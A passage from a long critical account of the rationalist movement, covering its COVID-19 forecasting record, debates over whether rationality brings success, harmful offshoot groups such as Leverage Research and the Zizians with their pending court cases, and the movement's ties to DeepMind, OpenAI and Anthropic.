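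This was good advice, and it came before most people had changed anything about their lives, but others had given warnings earlier. Two days before, Nancy Messonnier, a senior official at the American public health agency, had told reporters that disruption to everyday life might be severe. By the close of trading on the day the essay appeared, American shares had fallen 12% from their peak of the previous week. Discussion on LessWrong had begun in late January, but so had warnings from epidemiologists, and many people with family in China were already taking precautions.

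Members went on to do useful work on COVID. A group of housemates built the microCOVID Project, a calculator that estimated the risk of a dinner or a bus ride in units of a one-in-a-million chance of infection. Rationalists in another project, Epidemic Forecasting, advised national governments. By October, Falkovich was writing that rationalists had done "amazingly well" with the pandemic.

The failures are less well known. On 20 February 2020, Tetlock's superforecasters, whose methods rationalists most admire, gave only a 3% chance that the world would have more than 200,000 COVID cases a month later, which it did. At Christmas 2020, Zvi Mowshowitz, whose weekly COVID summaries many members relied on, predicted that a more contagious strain from Britain would probably cause an enormous wave in America in the spring. Cases rose in April, but to less than a third of their January peak. In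 February 2021, John Wentworth, a popular LessWrong writer, described making a vaccine at home from a published recipe and taking it. He also reported that ordinary blood tests then found no antibodies.

A commenter in the LessWrong thread on *Where are all the successful rationalists?* claimed that members had caught COVID-19 less often than base rates would predict. That may be true, but most members worked with computers and could stay at home, and nobody seems to have compared their infection rate with that of other programmers.

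Successful predictions can mislead when no one keeps a record of the others. Suppose members raise ten alarms in a decade and give each a 20% chance of proving justified. Two of them do, as expected if the members are well calibrated. An admirer who cites only those two will credit the community with near-perfect foresight, and a critic who cites only the other eight will call it hysterical. Both would be wrong, and only a full record with the original probabilities could show it. The COVID warnings deserve some credit, because members followed the norm of taking ideas seriously by acting while others waited, and it worked, but they are one event, chosen afterwards because it turned out well.

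### Whether rationality makes people successful

Yudkowsky thought that rationalists should "win", meaning that they should achieve their goals as well as hold accurate beliefs. Alexander disputed this within weeks of LessWrong's launch. In *Extreme Rationality* (2009), he accepted that ordinary good sense is useful, but asked what the special techniques taught on Overcoming Bias and LessWrong had added for people who were already intelligent and scientifically literate. Another member had recently invited readers to list the benefits, and only a handful replied, mostly with impractical ones. Alexander argued that even a useless method should have produced more testimonials, because of placebo effects and people's wish to have spent their time well. He said he had gained a great deal of clarity but almost nothing practical.

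His main explanation was akrasia, or weakness of will. He compared willpower to the scarcest ingredient in a chemical reaction, which limits the output however much of the other ingredients, such as better reasoning, is added. He also thought that people who are foolish about politics or religion are often shrewd in business, and that much skill works without theory, as when a good pool player pots balls without using calculus. Luck, height and charm matter too. He guessed that the correlation between the special techniques and success was closer to 0.1 than to 1.

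Alexander also had a historical reason for doubt. In the 1930s Alfred Korzybski founded General Semantics, a training in clear thinking about language, and he later claimed that it could have prevented the Second World War. His followers did not include an unusual number of geniuses. As far as Alexander knew, the only one to build an empire on Korzybski's ideas was L. Ron Hubbard, the founder of Scientology.

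Alexander then counted his own conscious decisions for several days, noting which ones the special techniques might have changed. Almost none qualified, and he often failed to carry out those that did. Salamon answered that intelligent people still make many predictable mistakes. Some, for example, train for years for a job for the money without looking up what it pays or how likely they are to get it. Her example is convincing, but fixing that mistake only takes looking up the information, which Alexander would have counted as normal good sense.

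The fullest defence came ten years later, in Falkovich's *Is Rationalist Self-Improvement Real?* (2019). He imagined a world that had forgotten the idea of practising basketball, where scholars explained differences between players by genes and incentives. When a few amateurs practised and improved, everyone attributed it to selection. He agreed that akrasia matters but argued that it acts earlier, stopping most readers from ever trying the techniques. By his figures, only 7% of the people who answered a LessWrong survey had attended a workshop and only 20% had ever written a post.

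Falkovich's best point is that even a correlation of 0.1 would reflect a large effect. Using a Slate Star Codex survey in which about a quarter of respondents had come from LessWrong, he raised those people's incomes by 25% in the data. The correlation between coming from LessWrong and income moved only from −0.01 to 0.02. He calculated that their incomes would have to triple for it to reach 0.1. That figure is so high largely because a few respondents had enormous incomes. With the spread of incomes in the 2024 LessWrong census, where the standard deviation was about twice the mean, a rise of roughly 50% would be enough, though that would still be a very large gain from reading a website. Falkovich thinks the real gain might be 3% a year, which nobody would notice at first but which compounds to about 27% after eight years.

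So a survey could miss a worthwhile gain, but this one provides no evidence that the gain exists. The correlation of −0.01 means that readers who came from LessWrong earned about the same as the blog's other readers. This is a fairer comparison than one with the general public, because both groups like the same sort of writing, but the other readers may have picked up the same ideas from Alexander.

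Alexander and Falkovich also graded the community's record on Bitcoin. LessWrong first discussed it in early 2011, when a coin cost 91 cents, and Gwern Branwen suggested that it might one day be worth more than $10,000. Among 1,289 readers who had come from LessWrong, 15% later made over $1,000 from cryptocurrency and 3% made over $100,000. Alexander gave the community a C because most people had passed up an opportunity that came to them without effort. Falkovich gave it an A because many of those readers had joined too late or had no money to invest, and he estimated that at most 1% of Americans had done as well. Neither compared the readers with other young male programmers, which is the comparison that matters because that group also heard about Bitcoin early.

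In the discussion that followed, Falkovich told Alexander that he knew people in New York who matched his rationalist friends in age, class and intelligence but picked shares by instinct and stayed in jobs they hated. Another commenter doubted that the community had changed anybody in this respect and suspected that people who mainly worry about seeming odd never join. Alexander granted that rationalists might be about 10% better at some things after a fair amount of work, but thought the same effort spent in other ways would achieve at least as much. He argued that people have wanted money and love for thousands of years, so any trick they could discover just by thinking should already be well known. Someone replied with the example of if-then planning, a simple trick that had no formal name until the 1990s, and Alexander admitted that this one puzzled him.

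*Where are all the successful rationalists?* first appeared on the blog Applied Divinity Studies in September 2020. Its anonymous writer considered a few candidates, such as the philosophers Nick Bostrom and William MacAskill and the founders of GiveWell, but discounted them because they had succeeded largely by persuading others that their ideas matter. Rationalist blogs had mostly distracted the writer at work and made their conversations worse, but the writer kept reading because the blogs made them "feel less alone", which fits Constantin's picture of a refuge.

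Several people on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that the essay never said what rationalists were supposed to win at. Most rationalists want to understand the world and write about it, and few are trying to get rich. A participant in an earlier argument, *No Really Why Aren't Rationalists Winning* (2018), had similarly called truth-seeking the community's comparative advantage. This position is reasonable, but accepting it means giving up a good part of the original promise.

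In 2020, an exasperated LessWrong member listed the community's successes: the response to COVID, millions made from Bitcoin, a start-up valued at $200 million, and internationally ranked players of the card game Magic: The Gathering. Another member pointed out that one of those players, Mowshowitz, entered the game's hall of fame in 2007, two years before LessWrong existed. The list's biggest financial success was Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange collapsed in 2022. He was convicted of fraud the next year and is serving a 25-year sentence.

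Most of the people on such lists were clever and ambitious before they read Yudkowsky. Alexander wrote in 2009 that he couldn't think of anyone who had started only a little above average, taken up the techniques, and become successful because of them. Nobody in these arguments offered a clear counterexample. The question would be easier to settle if members had recorded their goals when they joined, because each person's results could then at least be compared with their earlier plans.

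### The skulls

Korzybski's story underlies a more general charge, that the movement repeats the errors of earlier people who tried to rebuild thought or society on rational lines. In the skulls essay Alexander answered such criticism from writers including the economists Tyler Cowen and Noah Smith. He wrote that critics accuse rationalists of trusting pure thought, despising experts, ignoring emotion and forgetting how badly Soviet planning went. He compared these critics to people who tell economists that nobody is perfectly rational, when economists already know this and the objection has become a cliché partly because they raised it themselves.

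In "Yes, We Have Noticed the Skulls", Scott Alexander wrote that rationalists knew about the mistakes of earlier reformers and were trying to do the opposite. He had reviewed books about several who failed, including the architect Le Corbusier and the British socialists Sidney and Beatrice Webb. Members call themselves "aspiring" rationalists and keep public lists of their mistakes, and about a fifth of those over 30 in his latest survey had doctorates. He still expected them to make horrendous mistakes, but new ones.

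The community prizes steelmanning, but the first commenter objected that Alexander had attacked a straw man. The same reader said that Will Wilkinson, one of the critics Alexander had linked to, made the better argument that getting the right answer to everything is usually the wrong goal. Alexander replied that he had answered Wilkinson elsewhere, and that plenty of people really did make the weak arguments. Both points are fair, but someone who read only the essay would not learn what the strong criticism was.

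The movement's own literature on bias teaches that knowing about a mistake does not prevent it. Yudkowsky warned rationalists in 2009 that a school of thinking could flourish without testing its methods, yet CFAR spent years choosing its classes by how much students liked them. Alexander's defence would be stronger if he had pointed to decisions the community made differently because of what it had read. His best example is "Chesterton's fence", the rule that one shouldn't remove an old institution before finding out why it is there. Members do use this rule against one another in argument.

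Another commenter argued that rationalists should expect their own movement to drift towards religion, since they believe that people are drawn to religion whether or not it is true. The commenter added that rationalists may be more susceptible than most, because many of them have had little company and could be tempted to agree with others in order to be accepted. This concern fits the surveys and Constantin's essay rather well.

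## Why some groups in the community turned harmful

A few small groups confirmed the worry that lonely people may agree with almost anything to belong. Ozy Brennan, a rationalist and animal welfare researcher, knows of perhaps half a dozen that adopted very strange beliefs, including two that ended up dealing with what they took to be demons. Brennan interviewed ten people associated with such groups, including former partners and the father of their child's best friend, for *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, which the magazine *Asterisk* published in August 2025. An outsider would probably not have got such frank answers, but Brennan is too close to the subject to be a neutral judge of it.

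Newspapers tend to call these groups cults. A politer term is "high-demand group", meaning one that demands extreme commitment and controls much of its members' lives. The three best-documented cases are a research organisation, a festival camp and a circle of friends whom police link to several killings.

### Leverage Research and Black Lotus

Leverage Research, founded in 2011, tried to build a complete theory of human psychology. Its Connection Theory was supposed to explain how a person's goals and beliefs fit together. Researchers drew charts of one another's minds and practised "belief reporting", in which people resolve to tell the truth and then say what they believe. They then tried to live by the results. Brennan writes that someone who reported not loving a partner might end the relationship, even if the report reflected only a passing irritation.

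When the theory proved incomplete, the researchers turned to bodywork and other alternative practices. They came to think that mental processes, which they called demons, could pass between people through tiny facial expressions. The word began as a metaphor, but many of them gradually came to believe in the occult. Even deciding whose turn it was to fetch the groceries meant working around colleagues' beliefs about magic. Factions fought one another with rituals, and the organisation broke up in 2019.

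Brennan's interviewees did not blame any one person for the harm at Leverage. A trainer who broke somebody down in a six-hour session might be unable to sleep because of her own panic attacks. In October 2021 a former member published a long account of the psychological harm she suffered there, which set off weeks of argument on LessWrong. Leverage is now a much smaller organization that studies the history of science.

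Black Lotus was a camp at Burning Man, an annual festival in the Nevada desert, and took much of its philosophy from a role-playing game about magicians. Its leader taught that people are selfish and constantly deceive themselves and others, and that men mostly act to get sex and women to get resources for their children. Whenever an outsider was popular, he found or invented a way that person exploited the weak. One former member thought this did more harm than the sexual violations or the pressure to take drugs, because it took so long to trust anyone again. Several women have accused the leader of abuse, and Brennan calls him an alleged rapist.

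Another member remembered being stuck in a dead-end job until the leader put him in charge of building the camp. He managed a dozen people for sixteen hours a day and was good at it.

### The Zizians and the courts

Outsiders named the Zizians after Jack LaSota, a transgender woman who writes as Ziz. She studied computer science, spent a lot of time on LessWrong and moved to the Bay Area to help save the world. Leslie (2025), in *Rationalist Cults of Silicon Valley*, describes her wearing a black cape and gathering highly educated followers, most of them transgender women or nonbinary people. The group believed that the two halves of the brain can sleep separately, and came to despise mainstream rationalists.

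Six people, two of them Zizians, have died in four incidents. In November 2022, tenants allegedly attacked their elderly landlord with a sword in Vallejo, California, and he shot two of them, killing one. That New Year's Eve, a married couple were shot dead in their home in Pennsylvania. On 17 January 2025, the landlord was stabbed to death. Three days later, a shoot-out at a traffic stop in Vermont killed a Border Patrol agent and a member of the group.

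No convictions for any of these killings were known by early December 2026. The newest homicide charges came in June 2026, when prosecutors charged the Pennsylvania couple's estranged daughter with first-degree murder and conspiracy in their deaths, according to VTDigger's *Zizian member tied to border patrol agent killing in Vermont now charged* (2026). The chief prosecutor admitted to having no "smoking gun", doubted that she had acted alone and found the motive hard to explain. She had denied the killings in a twenty-page handwritten letter, which WHYY's *Member of cultlike Zizian group, a Delco native* reported in 2025.

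In California, Courthouse News' *Judge confirms trial date for ‘Zizian cult’ murder case* (2025) reported that two tenants would stand trial for attempting to murder their landlord and for the resulting death of their friend. A judge then halted the case against one of them because of doubts about the defendant's fitness for trial, and Washington Examiner's *‘Zizian’ suspect to represent self at trial* (2026) described the proceedings as derailed in January. A third defendant pleaded not guilty in March 2025 to murdering the landlord. Prosecutors allege that he wanted to stop the landlord from testifying against the other two (Hopkins, 2025).

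The woman who drove the car in Vermont faces a federal murder charge and possibly the death penalty. In a filing, her lawyers questioned the accuracy of the officers' accounts (Keays, 2026, *'Substantial concerns'*). At the end of September the judge held the first hearing in more than a year and complained that the government was sharing its evidence too slowly. He set another hearing for 23 November (Keays, 2026, *'If you can't do it, I'll do it'*).

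Prosecutors have not charged LaSota with any of the killings. She faces trespassing, gun and drug charges in Maryland, and a federal grand jury there indicted her for possessing firearms and ammunition as a fugitive. In March 2026 her lawyer told the federal judge that she might not be competent to stand trial, and the judge ordered an evaluation, AP reported. By 12 November she was due to represent herself (Fenton, 2026, *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*). She rejects the labels "Zizian" and "cult". Brennan and Leslie both write about some of the attacks as if the group's guilt were settled, though legally it isn't.

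### Who joins, and whom they trust

Brennan traces the trouble to the Sequences' implied promise that anyone who learns the art of thinking better will become brilliant, productive and happy, and will help decide the future of humanity. Some readers arrive wanting a wise authority to remake them, and they keep looking for one after they are disappointed to find ordinary people offering a little statistics and some advice they could have found in a therapy workbook.

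The promise appeals most to people who badly need it. According to Brennan, most members of the harmful groups were in a precarious position, for example because they were mentally ill, out of work or barely able to pay Bay Area rents. Many were transgender people whose families had cut them off and who found acceptance in the group. People with nowhere else to go are easier to mistreat and find it harder to leave.

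All this would be just as true of a sales scheme, a self-help seminar or a strict church. The Zizians don't fit this explanation neatly either. *From NASA intern to national fugitive* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025) reports that the woman accused of killing her parents had two degrees, a string of honours and research internships at leading children's hospitals. *How a California math genius spiraled into Zizian ideology and violence* (Open Vallejo, 2025) describes one of the accused tenants as a promising mathematician whose life began to fall apart after an arrest at a protest against a nonprofit, so the visible trouble came after involvement with the group. People with good records can be very unhappy in private, but nobody could have picked these people out as vulnerable.

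Brennan also interviewed a man who was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he joined Benton House, the first rationalist shared house. He told himself each morning that the future of the universe depended on his getting up and learning to program. He learned, and now works as a programmer and gives money to charity. He was as vulnerable as the others and believed as fervently, but his housemates helped him build a stable life. One interviewee thought the early members had stopped helping newcomers like him once they were doing well themselves. Brennan isn't sure, since some people came to harm in the early community too.

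Brennan's next explanation is distrust of experts. Rationalists think that society is badly wrong about AI and that official science is often unreliable, so they try to work things out for themselves. Some find that they can't, and look for someone who can. An AI researcher who knew members of both Leverage and the Zizians said that such people "do outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities."

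Patients who give up on doctors and follow a healer make the same mistake. Rationalists have an extra reason to make it, because members who ignored official advice early in the COVID-19 pandemic turned out to be right, which makes the next confident dissenter easier to believe. But deference alone seems fairly harmless. Many effective altruists defer to senior colleagues, and Brennan thinks this has led to nothing worse than shallow opinions about charities.

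### Acting on the theory

Most of Brennan's interviewees said that the groups' beliefs were the core of the problem, because members acted on them, and that isolation made things worse. The community's norms of "taking ideas seriously" and "agency" encourage people to act on their beliefs. Academics who study cults, by contrast, often treat doctrine as superficial and attribute the harm to lost sleep, isolation and threats.

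The Zizians' belief was a version of decision theory. The two-box puzzle known as Newcomb's problem had led Yudkowsky towards theories in which people should choose as if setting a policy that others can predict. For example, blackmailers have no reason to threaten someone known never to pay. According to Brennan, the Zizians turned this into a rule to always escalate when threatened.

A policy of always fighting threats fails when it doesn't deter enough of them. Suppose someone loses 100 by giving in to a threat and 1,000 by fighting it. Always fighting is then better than always giving in only if their reputation prevents more than nine threats in ten. It might do so among people who have read one another's blogs, but a landlord who wants his rent or an officer making a traffic stop has never heard of the policy, so it can't deter them.

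Brennan has no doubt that this theory caused the violence. The Zizians had argued for it for years before anybody used a weapon, and the man accused of murdering the landlord seems to have had little contact with LaSota beyond reading her blog, so no one was there to coerce him. But Brennan concedes that the group has no former members to interview and that anything said about its inner life is speculative. Prosecutors suggest that the landlord was murdered to silence him as a witness, which is a much more common motive. The evidence that beliefs caused the harm is stronger for Leverage, where the people who acted on the theory can describe what they did and why.

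Some interviewees thought that consequentialism, the view that only an action's results make it right or wrong, was the riskiest idea to take literally. The leader of Black Lotus persuaded people that he would achieve marvellous things once he was no longer depressed, and that no sacrifice of their money, time or bodies was therefore too great. This reasoning has no natural limit. If someone might save all eight billion people alive, even a one-in-a-billion chance that a favour will help him do it is worth eight lives on average, but the person asking for the favour made up that probability.

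Belief in an approaching catastrophe from AI raises the stakes in the same way. Most people lack the skills to work on AI safety. Brennan describes people who are convinced that humanity may soon die out but cannot get a job preventing it. They attach themselves to any project that might help, or spend years trying to repair their own minds. Anna Salamon of CFAR told the *New York Times* in 2025 that expecting AI to bring either utopia or extinction was already partway to the dynamics of a doomsday cult. She thought LaSota and her friends had come to California hoping to be "main characters" and decided to be them anyway after finding that they weren't.

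The role in saving the world that this account describes sets rationalists apart from most subcultures, but not from apocalyptic sects. Leslie recalls the 1993 siege at Waco, where negotiations failed partly because the FBI couldn't quite believe that the Branch Davidians meant what they said about the end of the world.

### What the groups did all day

Brennan's most useful question was about daily life. People from the harmful groups described constant talk about psychology and each other, including ten-hour conversations about whether eating the last chip meant that someone intended to let their comrades down. People from the demanding groups that turned out well had learned to drive, got a first programming job, played calibration games, or once scrambled about thirty eggs in a wok.

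The same contrast appeared within individual groups. At Leverage, the team that developed a cryptocurrency stayed fairly normal, while the teams that spent their days probing one another's minds were known even internally as the cultish ones. At Black Lotus, the building work was the part members remembered fondly. Brennan explains that a practical task succeeds or fails whatever the group thinks, while five hours of discussion can make the smallest quarrel seem profound and impossible to resolve.

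These groups also lost their outside critics. When a follower objected to his behaviour, the leader of Black Lotus would sound out several others and send one who agreed with him to talk to the objector. If he asks four followers, and each has an independent one-in-four chance of agreeing with him, there is a 68% chance that at least one will, and the objector hears only from that one.

At Leverage the isolation was mostly accidental. Researchers lived together to save money, and the organisation handled their meals, transport and post, as well as their care when the sessions brought on a mental health crisis. It disliked dismissing anyone, so people who were suffering, or making others suffer, moved from team to team. Each team kept its work secret, so sensible people couldn't restrain the others. Other rationalists added to the isolation by treating Leverage staff with suspicion at parties,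 until the staff stopped going. Brennan now advises friends of people in such a group to keep seeing them and not to make them defend it.

The comparison between Leverage's teams is stronger evidence than the rest of the account, because the teams shared leaders, a city and a theory. It still can't show that the talk caused the harm. Nobody assigned people to teams at random, and unhappy people may have been drawn to the psychology work. A team that is falling apart will also talk about itself more.

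The Zizians are an awkward case because they had lived on a group of boats they called the Rationalist Fleet, and keeping boats afloat is very practical work. One of Brennan's interviewees didn't think they fitted the pattern at all. CFAR is awkward for a different reason. Brennan credits it with trying its techniques on volunteers for about an hour each and keeping the ones that seemed to make workshop participants happier and better off, but Salamon has blamed much the same habit, judging classes by how people reacted to them, for leading CFAR astray.

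Long conversations about people's inner lives are also common in the region. Brennan mentions the Esalen Institute, a retreat centre on the Californian coast that long predates LessWrong, and Circling, a form of group conversation about what the participants feel towards one another. Leverage may have more in common with groups like these than with a typical rationalist meetup.

### Whether rationalists are unusually prone to this

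One of Brennan's interviewees suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than anyone else, but that their dysfunction is more interesting. Abuse and even murder are common, and people talk about them more when the suspects have a philosophy. Testing this would require a definition of a harmful group, set in advance, and a list of every shared house, camp and project the community has formed, including the uneventful ones. It would also require the same for another subculture, with an equally thorough search for trouble in both. Rationalists write about so much online that their failures are easier to find than those of a small congregation or a meditation circle.

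No such count exists, and the result of a rough calculation depends heavily on how large one takes the community to be. The authorities attribute four killings to people in the Zizians' circle. Americans kill about 5 people in every 100,000 each year. Assuming the rate among people as educated as the rationalists is a tenth of that, one would expect about 0.4 killings over 15 years in a community of 5,000 members, and four is more than ten times as many. One would expect 7.5 if the community includes 100,000 regular readers of the blogs, and four is about half that. The four alleged killings also involve a single circle of friends, so they are more like one event than four independent ones.

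The same problem affects Brennan's count of half a dozen groups, which could be a large or tiny share of the community's close-knit projects. Readers can learn from the ten interviews how these groups went wrong, but little about how often this happens, because Brennan chose interviewees for their connection to such groups.

### Misconduct and breakdowns around the institutions

CFAR also played a part in the Black Lotus affair. A council of its alumni that handled disputes had considered complaints about the camp's leader and decided not to exclude him. In September 2018 several women published accounts of how he had treated them. CFAR then barred him from its events and disbanded the council, and in 2019 it published a statement of its mistakes. Asking volunteers to judge a man from their own social circle was a poor design, and CFAR's admission was unusually full for an organisation of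 its size.

In early 2023, *Time* reported that seven women had described harassment, coercion or assault in effective altruism, some of it in Bay Area circles that overlap with the rationalists. A trustee of one of effective altruism's main charities acknowledged that one account was about him and resigned, and the charity commissioned an outside investigation. A few weeks later, *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported similar complaints from women around the rationalist community. Both reports relied on people who were willing to come forward, so they show a pattern of complaints but not how common harassment or abuse was.

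A common feature of the complaints was that, in a small community, the same man might be a woman's housemate, be her lover's friend and have a say in whether she got a grant or a job. If she complained about him, she could lose her home, social life and career at once. Brennan's advice to keep work, housing and therapy separate, and to have friends outside the movement, would reduce that risk. Many churches and university departments have the same weakness, although a department usually has a personnel office outside the circle of friends.

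Accounts of mental breakdown came mainly from former staff. In October 2021 a former MIRI researcher wrote on LessWrong about a psychotic episode in 2017, and blamed it partly on secrecy at work and a climate where people feared their own ideas might help to destroy the world. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, replied that much of the trouble came from a separate circle that encouraged psychedelic drugs and a break with conventional thinking. People close to that circle disputed his account. Both explanations may be partly right, and an outsider can't separate the effects of the workplace from those of the drugs or of an illness that would have developed anyway. CFAR now warns applicants with a history of psychosis, which is sensible whatever the cause.

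Members disagree about how much further to go. Some want the community to keep well away from anything that resembles psychosis, such as sudden changes of belief and heavy drug use. Others fear that such a rule would treat ambition and odd ideas as symptoms and drive away the people who make the community worth joining.

### Bad luck or bad teaching

Defenders can point out that almost no rationalists have joined groups like these. Brennan describes a community of gossip, mutual support and vegan barbecues, which matches Sarah Constantin's picture of Berkeley as a refuge for odd people. Yudkowsky has shown little interest in leading a cult. He surrounds himself with people who disagree with him and has kept out of most community-building. The Zizians disrupted the mainstream rationalists' events, and somebody called the police at one protest.

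Critics answer that harmful groups have emerged too regularly for bad luck to explain them. Leslie admires much of the movement, but thinks it "not accidental" that some of its splinter groups became cults, because a movement that follows every argument to its conclusion will sometimes arrive at madness. The Nation (2025) blames the surrounding politics. It calls the Zizians an offshoot of Silicon Valley libertarianism and traces their beliefs to the same forums that influenced Peter Thiel and Elon Musk. It also rejects hints in right-wing publications that the group was violent because its members are transgender.

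Leslie's charge is the more persuasive, at least about where the ideas came from. LaSota's circle took the rationalist interest in decision theory to an extreme, and Leverage did the same with the hope of repairing the mind by studying it. But the forums *The Nation* blames have had far more readers than the Zizians have had members, so a shared source can't explain why only a few people became violent. It is also unclear whether AI was the group's central concern. Cathell (2026), in *Meet the AI doomsday death cult connected to a cross-country killing spree*, describes the group's single mission as thwarting AI, which makes it a convenient example in arguments over AI policy. The Associated Press, in a report WHYY carried as *A Vermont border agent’s death was the latest violence*, found the group's goals unclear and its writings as concerned with veganism and gender as with AI.

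Brennan ends by advising people to trust a chain of reasoning less the longer and more abstract it is, especially if it concludes that hurting somebody is all right. Brennan also advises keeping some "ethical injunctions", rules against acts such as murder that hold even when the argument for the act seems excellent. This advice doesn't ask rationalists to stop acting on their beliefs. Yudkowsky had made the same case in the Sequences in 2008, arguing that people are very good at finding noble reasons for what they already want to do. LaSota spent much of her time on LessWrong and had ample opportunity to read it.

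## How the movement shaped AI companies and AI policy

Far more people went from the rationalists' blogs and workshops into artificial intelligence than joined Leverage or the Zizians. Some took jobs at MIRI or other groups that try to make AI safe, and some at the companies that build it. Both admirers and critics often say that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, three of the leading AI companies, grew out of the movement. The evidence for this varies considerably by company.

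### From reader to recruit

A typical recruit read the Sequences or the Harry Potter novel as a student, went to a meetup and then a workshop, made friends in Berkeley, and heard about a job from them. The path could start in high school, because from 2012 CFAR also ran SPARC, a summer camp for gifted students.

The best figures come from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that now calls itself Coefficient Giving and funds much of the work on AI safety. In late 2020 it surveyed 217 people whom it expected to do valuable work for the long-term future, much of it on AI. Respondents rated 34 possible influences on their careers. Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* reports that Yudkowsky's writing did well on every measure, as did that of the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Peter Singer and the careers charity 80,000 Hours. CFAR and LessWrong did as well on some measures but worse on others. Respondents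 were also more likely to dislike the rationalist influences or say they had set them back.

People misremember why they chose a career, but this is fair evidence that the essays changed some lives. Much else mattered too. When respondents first named their most important influences, without a list to choose from, only about half the answers had any clear connection with effective altruism or its neighbours. The others included things like a supportive family. More than a third of respondents first met these ideas partly through a friend, partner or relative, so some of Yudkowsky's readers would probably have heard about AI risk without him. Rose warns that the data are mostly success stories. Anyone the rationalists had driven away altogether would not have been invited to take the survey.

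Coefficient Giving later surveyed staff at AI companies and safety organisations, along with promising newcomers. *The case for AI safety capacity building work* reports that in 2023, 60% of respondents, unprompted, named a programme the foundation was funding among their four main influences. University groups were the most common, at 25%. The two surveys asked different people different questions, but by 2023 student societies seem to have been a more common way into the field than blogs. The results are also likely to favour the foundation's grants, because it ran the survey itself.

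### Workshops that recruited for MIRI

According to a New York Times profile quoted in *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, CFAR's involvement began when Yudkowsky found that people struggled to think clearly about the dangers of AI, and Anna Salamon volunteered in 2011 to work out what to do about it. In July 2015 CFAR ran a three-week summer fellowship for MIRI. Open Philanthropy, one of CFAR's main donors, later wrote that CFAR had made only limited improvements over two years, with the fellowship as a possible exception because it had been fairly successful at finding staff for MIRI. In December 2016 Salamon announced that CFAR would focus on AI safety.

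From February 2018 CFAR and MIRI ran a series of workshops called AI Risk for Computer Scientists. They held eight that year and many more in 2019, before the pandemic ended CFAR's workshops in 2020. MIRI described the content as a mixture of rationality lessons, loosely like CFAR's, and discussions of when powerful AI might arrive and what the technical problems were. Staff were also looking for people MIRI might hire, and Salamon has since said that this distorted the teaching.

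MIRI was expanding at the time to pursue a new line of research, most of which it kept secret. In December 2020 it announced that this research had largely failed. Some of the recruits went on to other safety work, so the workshops may still have been useful, though not in the way their organizers intended.

In January 2017 CFAR published case studies claiming influence on MIRI, on an explanatory website called Arbital and on the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against catastrophic risks. Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the institute, has said that four of its five founders were CFAR alumni. CFAR published an impact report in December 2017, on the same day as an appeal for donations. It counted 909 workshop alumni by the summer of 2017, but it does not seem to have compared their careers with those of similar people who did not attend. The applicants it turned away at random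 in 2012 would have made a good comparison group.

### DeepMind and its first investor

From 2006 to 2012 Yudkowsky's institute held a conference called the Singularity Summit. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg both spoke there in August 2010, when they were starting DeepMind and needed money. Hassabis has said he met the investor Peter Thiel, already a donor to the institute, at a party at Thiel's house and caught his interest by talking about chess. Journalists credit Yudkowsky with the introduction. Thiel became DeepMind's first major backer, and Google bought the company in 2014.

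These facts are well established, but they don't show that the rationalists inspired DeepMind. Hassabis had wanted to build intelligent machines since he was a teenage chess player and games designer. Legg had written his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence, and traces his forecast of when it would arrive to a book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil. The two had met at University College London.

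Legg shared the movement's fears, and in 2011 he told a LessWrong interviewer that AI was his number one risk for the century. The movement gave DeepMind's founders a place to speak, an introduction to a backer and contact with other people who worried about AI. The introduction may have mattered a great deal, because in 2010 the firm had no product and an aim that most investors thought absurd. Without it, Hassabis and Legg might have found another backer within months, or given up and taken university jobs.

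### What Altman credited to Yudkowsky

In February 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, posted that Yudkowsky had in his opinion "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in artificial general intelligence, had helped DeepMind raise money when the idea was disreputable, and had been "critical in the decision to start openai". He added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for it.

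Altman was provoking a critic who wants AI development to stop, and he had no first-hand knowledge of DeepMind's early days. But he does know why he started OpenAI, and documents from 2015 partly support his account. In February of that year he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, and recommended Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). He thanked Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, among others, for reading his drafts on the subject. In May he emailed Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. In January, Musk had attended a Future of Life Institute conference in Puerto Rico, as had Hassabis and Yudkowsky. Musk and Altman launched OpenAI in December.

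The movement's influence is real but mostly indirect. Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher, had been writing about superintelligence since the 1990s, and his book drew on Yudkowsky's ideas as well as his own. Altman and Musk also had ordinary motives, including rivalry with Google. Most of the scientists who made OpenAI succeed, such as Ilya Sutskever, came from university research on neural networks and had no obvious connection with LessWrong.

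### Anthropic's founders and staff

Anthropic's connections are closer, but they run mainly through effective altruism. Seven former OpenAI employees, including Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, founded the company in 2021. When Open Philanthropy made a grant to OpenAI in 2017, it disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, an OpenAI researcher and longtime LessWrong contributor, lived with its head, Holden Karnofsky, who was engaged to Daniela Amodei. Karnofsky joined Anthropic in 2025. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) names two of the AI safety movement's most influential donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, as early investors in Anthropic.

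Rationalists are easier to find among AI companies' staff than among their founders. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, came from MIRI. Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026 with a public warning that AI might kill everyone. According to International Business Times' *AI Researcher Warns Humanity Could Be at Risk by 2030* (2026), he accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence without dealing properly with the risks. The Wall Street Journal found that Coxon had spent formative years among London's rationalists. His career fits both the defenders' and the critics' accounts of the movement, since he helped build the systems and then tried to stop them.

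Kleske (2026) claims in *Rationalists*, a critical primer, that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind all "trace their intellectual DNA" to the rationalist subculture. That fairly describes the fears that led people to start OpenAI and Anthropic, but it is much less true of DeepMind and untrue of the technology. Neural networks, chips and the transformer design behind today's chatbots came from universities, chipmakers and Google.

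### Whether the movement hastened what it feared

Altman meant his remark as a compliment, but to people who share Yudkowsky's fears it is an accusation. In full, the argument behind it runs:

1. The movement persuaded able and wealthy people that general AI was possible, at a time when most experts thought it fanciful.
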